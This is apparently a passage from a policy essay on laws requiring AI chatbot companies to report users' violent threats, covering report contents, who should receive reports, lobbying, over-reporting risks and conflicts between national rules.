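The law is part of the problem. Companies must file a report, but the statute leaves most of its contents to their "sole discretion". Some companies left out basic information about the suspect or did not state whether an employee had viewed the file, which affects whether the police need a warrant to open it. Companies can be fined for knowingly failing to report and have broad protection from lawsuits over the reports they make, so they have a much stronger reason to file a report than to make it a good one.

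Congress changed the system in May 2024 with the REPORT Act. Companies must now keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days, which gives police more time to investigate. They must also report child sex trafficking and online enticement of children. The maximum fine for a large company's first failure to report rose from $150,000 to $850,000. But the Act still lets companies decide what a report contains, so it increased their incentive to file reports more than their incentive to make those reports useful.

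The center received 20.5 million reports in 2024, down from 36.2 million the year before, partly because of a new way to combine duplicate reports about the same viral material. Reports of online enticement nearly tripled to more than 546,000. Report quality is still a problem, including among companies that build AI. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had sent the center a huge number of reports about abuse images found in AI training data. Amazon didn't say where the images came from, so the center could do little with the reports.

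A law on threats could avoid the worst of this by specifying what each report must contain. A report on Owen might have to include the messages about the shooting, the surrounding conversation, his contact details and the reviewer's reasons for believing him. Congress could also limit protection from lawsuits to cases where a person reviewed the conversation before the company reported it.

Even good reports of threats are useful only if someone acts on them. In January 2018, a caller warned the FBI's national tip line that a young man in Florida had guns and might attack a school. The FBI did not pass the warning to its Miami office, and the man killed 17 people in Parkland the next month. A clearinghouse for threats would therefore need its own deadlines and a record of what the police did with each report.

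The law would also need to say who runs the body that receives reports. A police body could check at once whether Owen owned a gun or had a history of violence, but it would build up files on many people who had done nothing wrong. An independent body could screen out weak reports before the police saw them, but it would have fewer records to check. If the police ran it, the law could limit the files they kept by requiring them to delete reports that led to no further action.

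### Authority, speed and lobbying

Legislators can consider people whom a company or a jury may overlook, including harmless users affected by a reporting system and people who might be attacked. Voters can remove legislators, but they have no such power over companies, whose promises are often weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only about half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also notes that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, though other companies may keep using its technology. Families who sue a bankrupt company may collect little, which is a reason to set rules before harm occurs.

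Laws are slow, however. OpenAI promised a new threshold within days of meeting Canadian ministers. The government took about four more months to introduce Bill C-34, and it still has to pass the bill, set up the Commission and write the regulations. A decision on mandatory reporting could come four years or more after that. OpenAI's promise was voluntary, though, and its details are still secret. A legislature could act sooner by passing a short law on publication first and setting the threshold after companies had reported a year or two of results.

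Companies can also influence the laws meant to control them. In *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, McQue (2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules that exempted some of their key products. An exemption for general-purpose assistants, for example, could leave out the chatbots that most people use. Legislators need the companies' technical advice, but they can get it in public hearings where others can challenge it.

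The danger of over-reporting depends on how the law is written. If only missed threats led to fines, companies would protect themselves by reporting doubtful cases, including some harmless users. A law could also penalise reports that no person had reviewed, or forbid companies to report anyone who did not meet the threshold. Bill C-34 sets no such limit on reporting, although Canada's privacy law already restricts what companies may disclose without consent. One exception in that law lets a company share information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but the company must promptly tell the user in writing.

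A government could also misuse a reporting system. It could extend a rule about threats to kill to cover threats to property, and then angry messages about politicians. Legislators could make that harder by listing the covered harms in the statute, so that a minister or regulator could not add to them alone. They could also require a judge's approval before prosecutors used a referred chat as evidence, as Cheon and colleagues recommend.

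National rules may conflict even if each is sensible. Suppose Owen lives in Canada, uses an American chatbot and threatens someone in Germany. Canadian guidelines might call for a report to the RCMP, while EU law might require one to the German police. If the US Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception lets the company disclose messages only to American authorities. The company might have to send Owen's messages to the FBI and ask it to pass them on, unless he had consented to wider disclosure in the terms of service. Governments could agree on a faster route for urgent threats without agreeing on every detail of the threshold for reporting.
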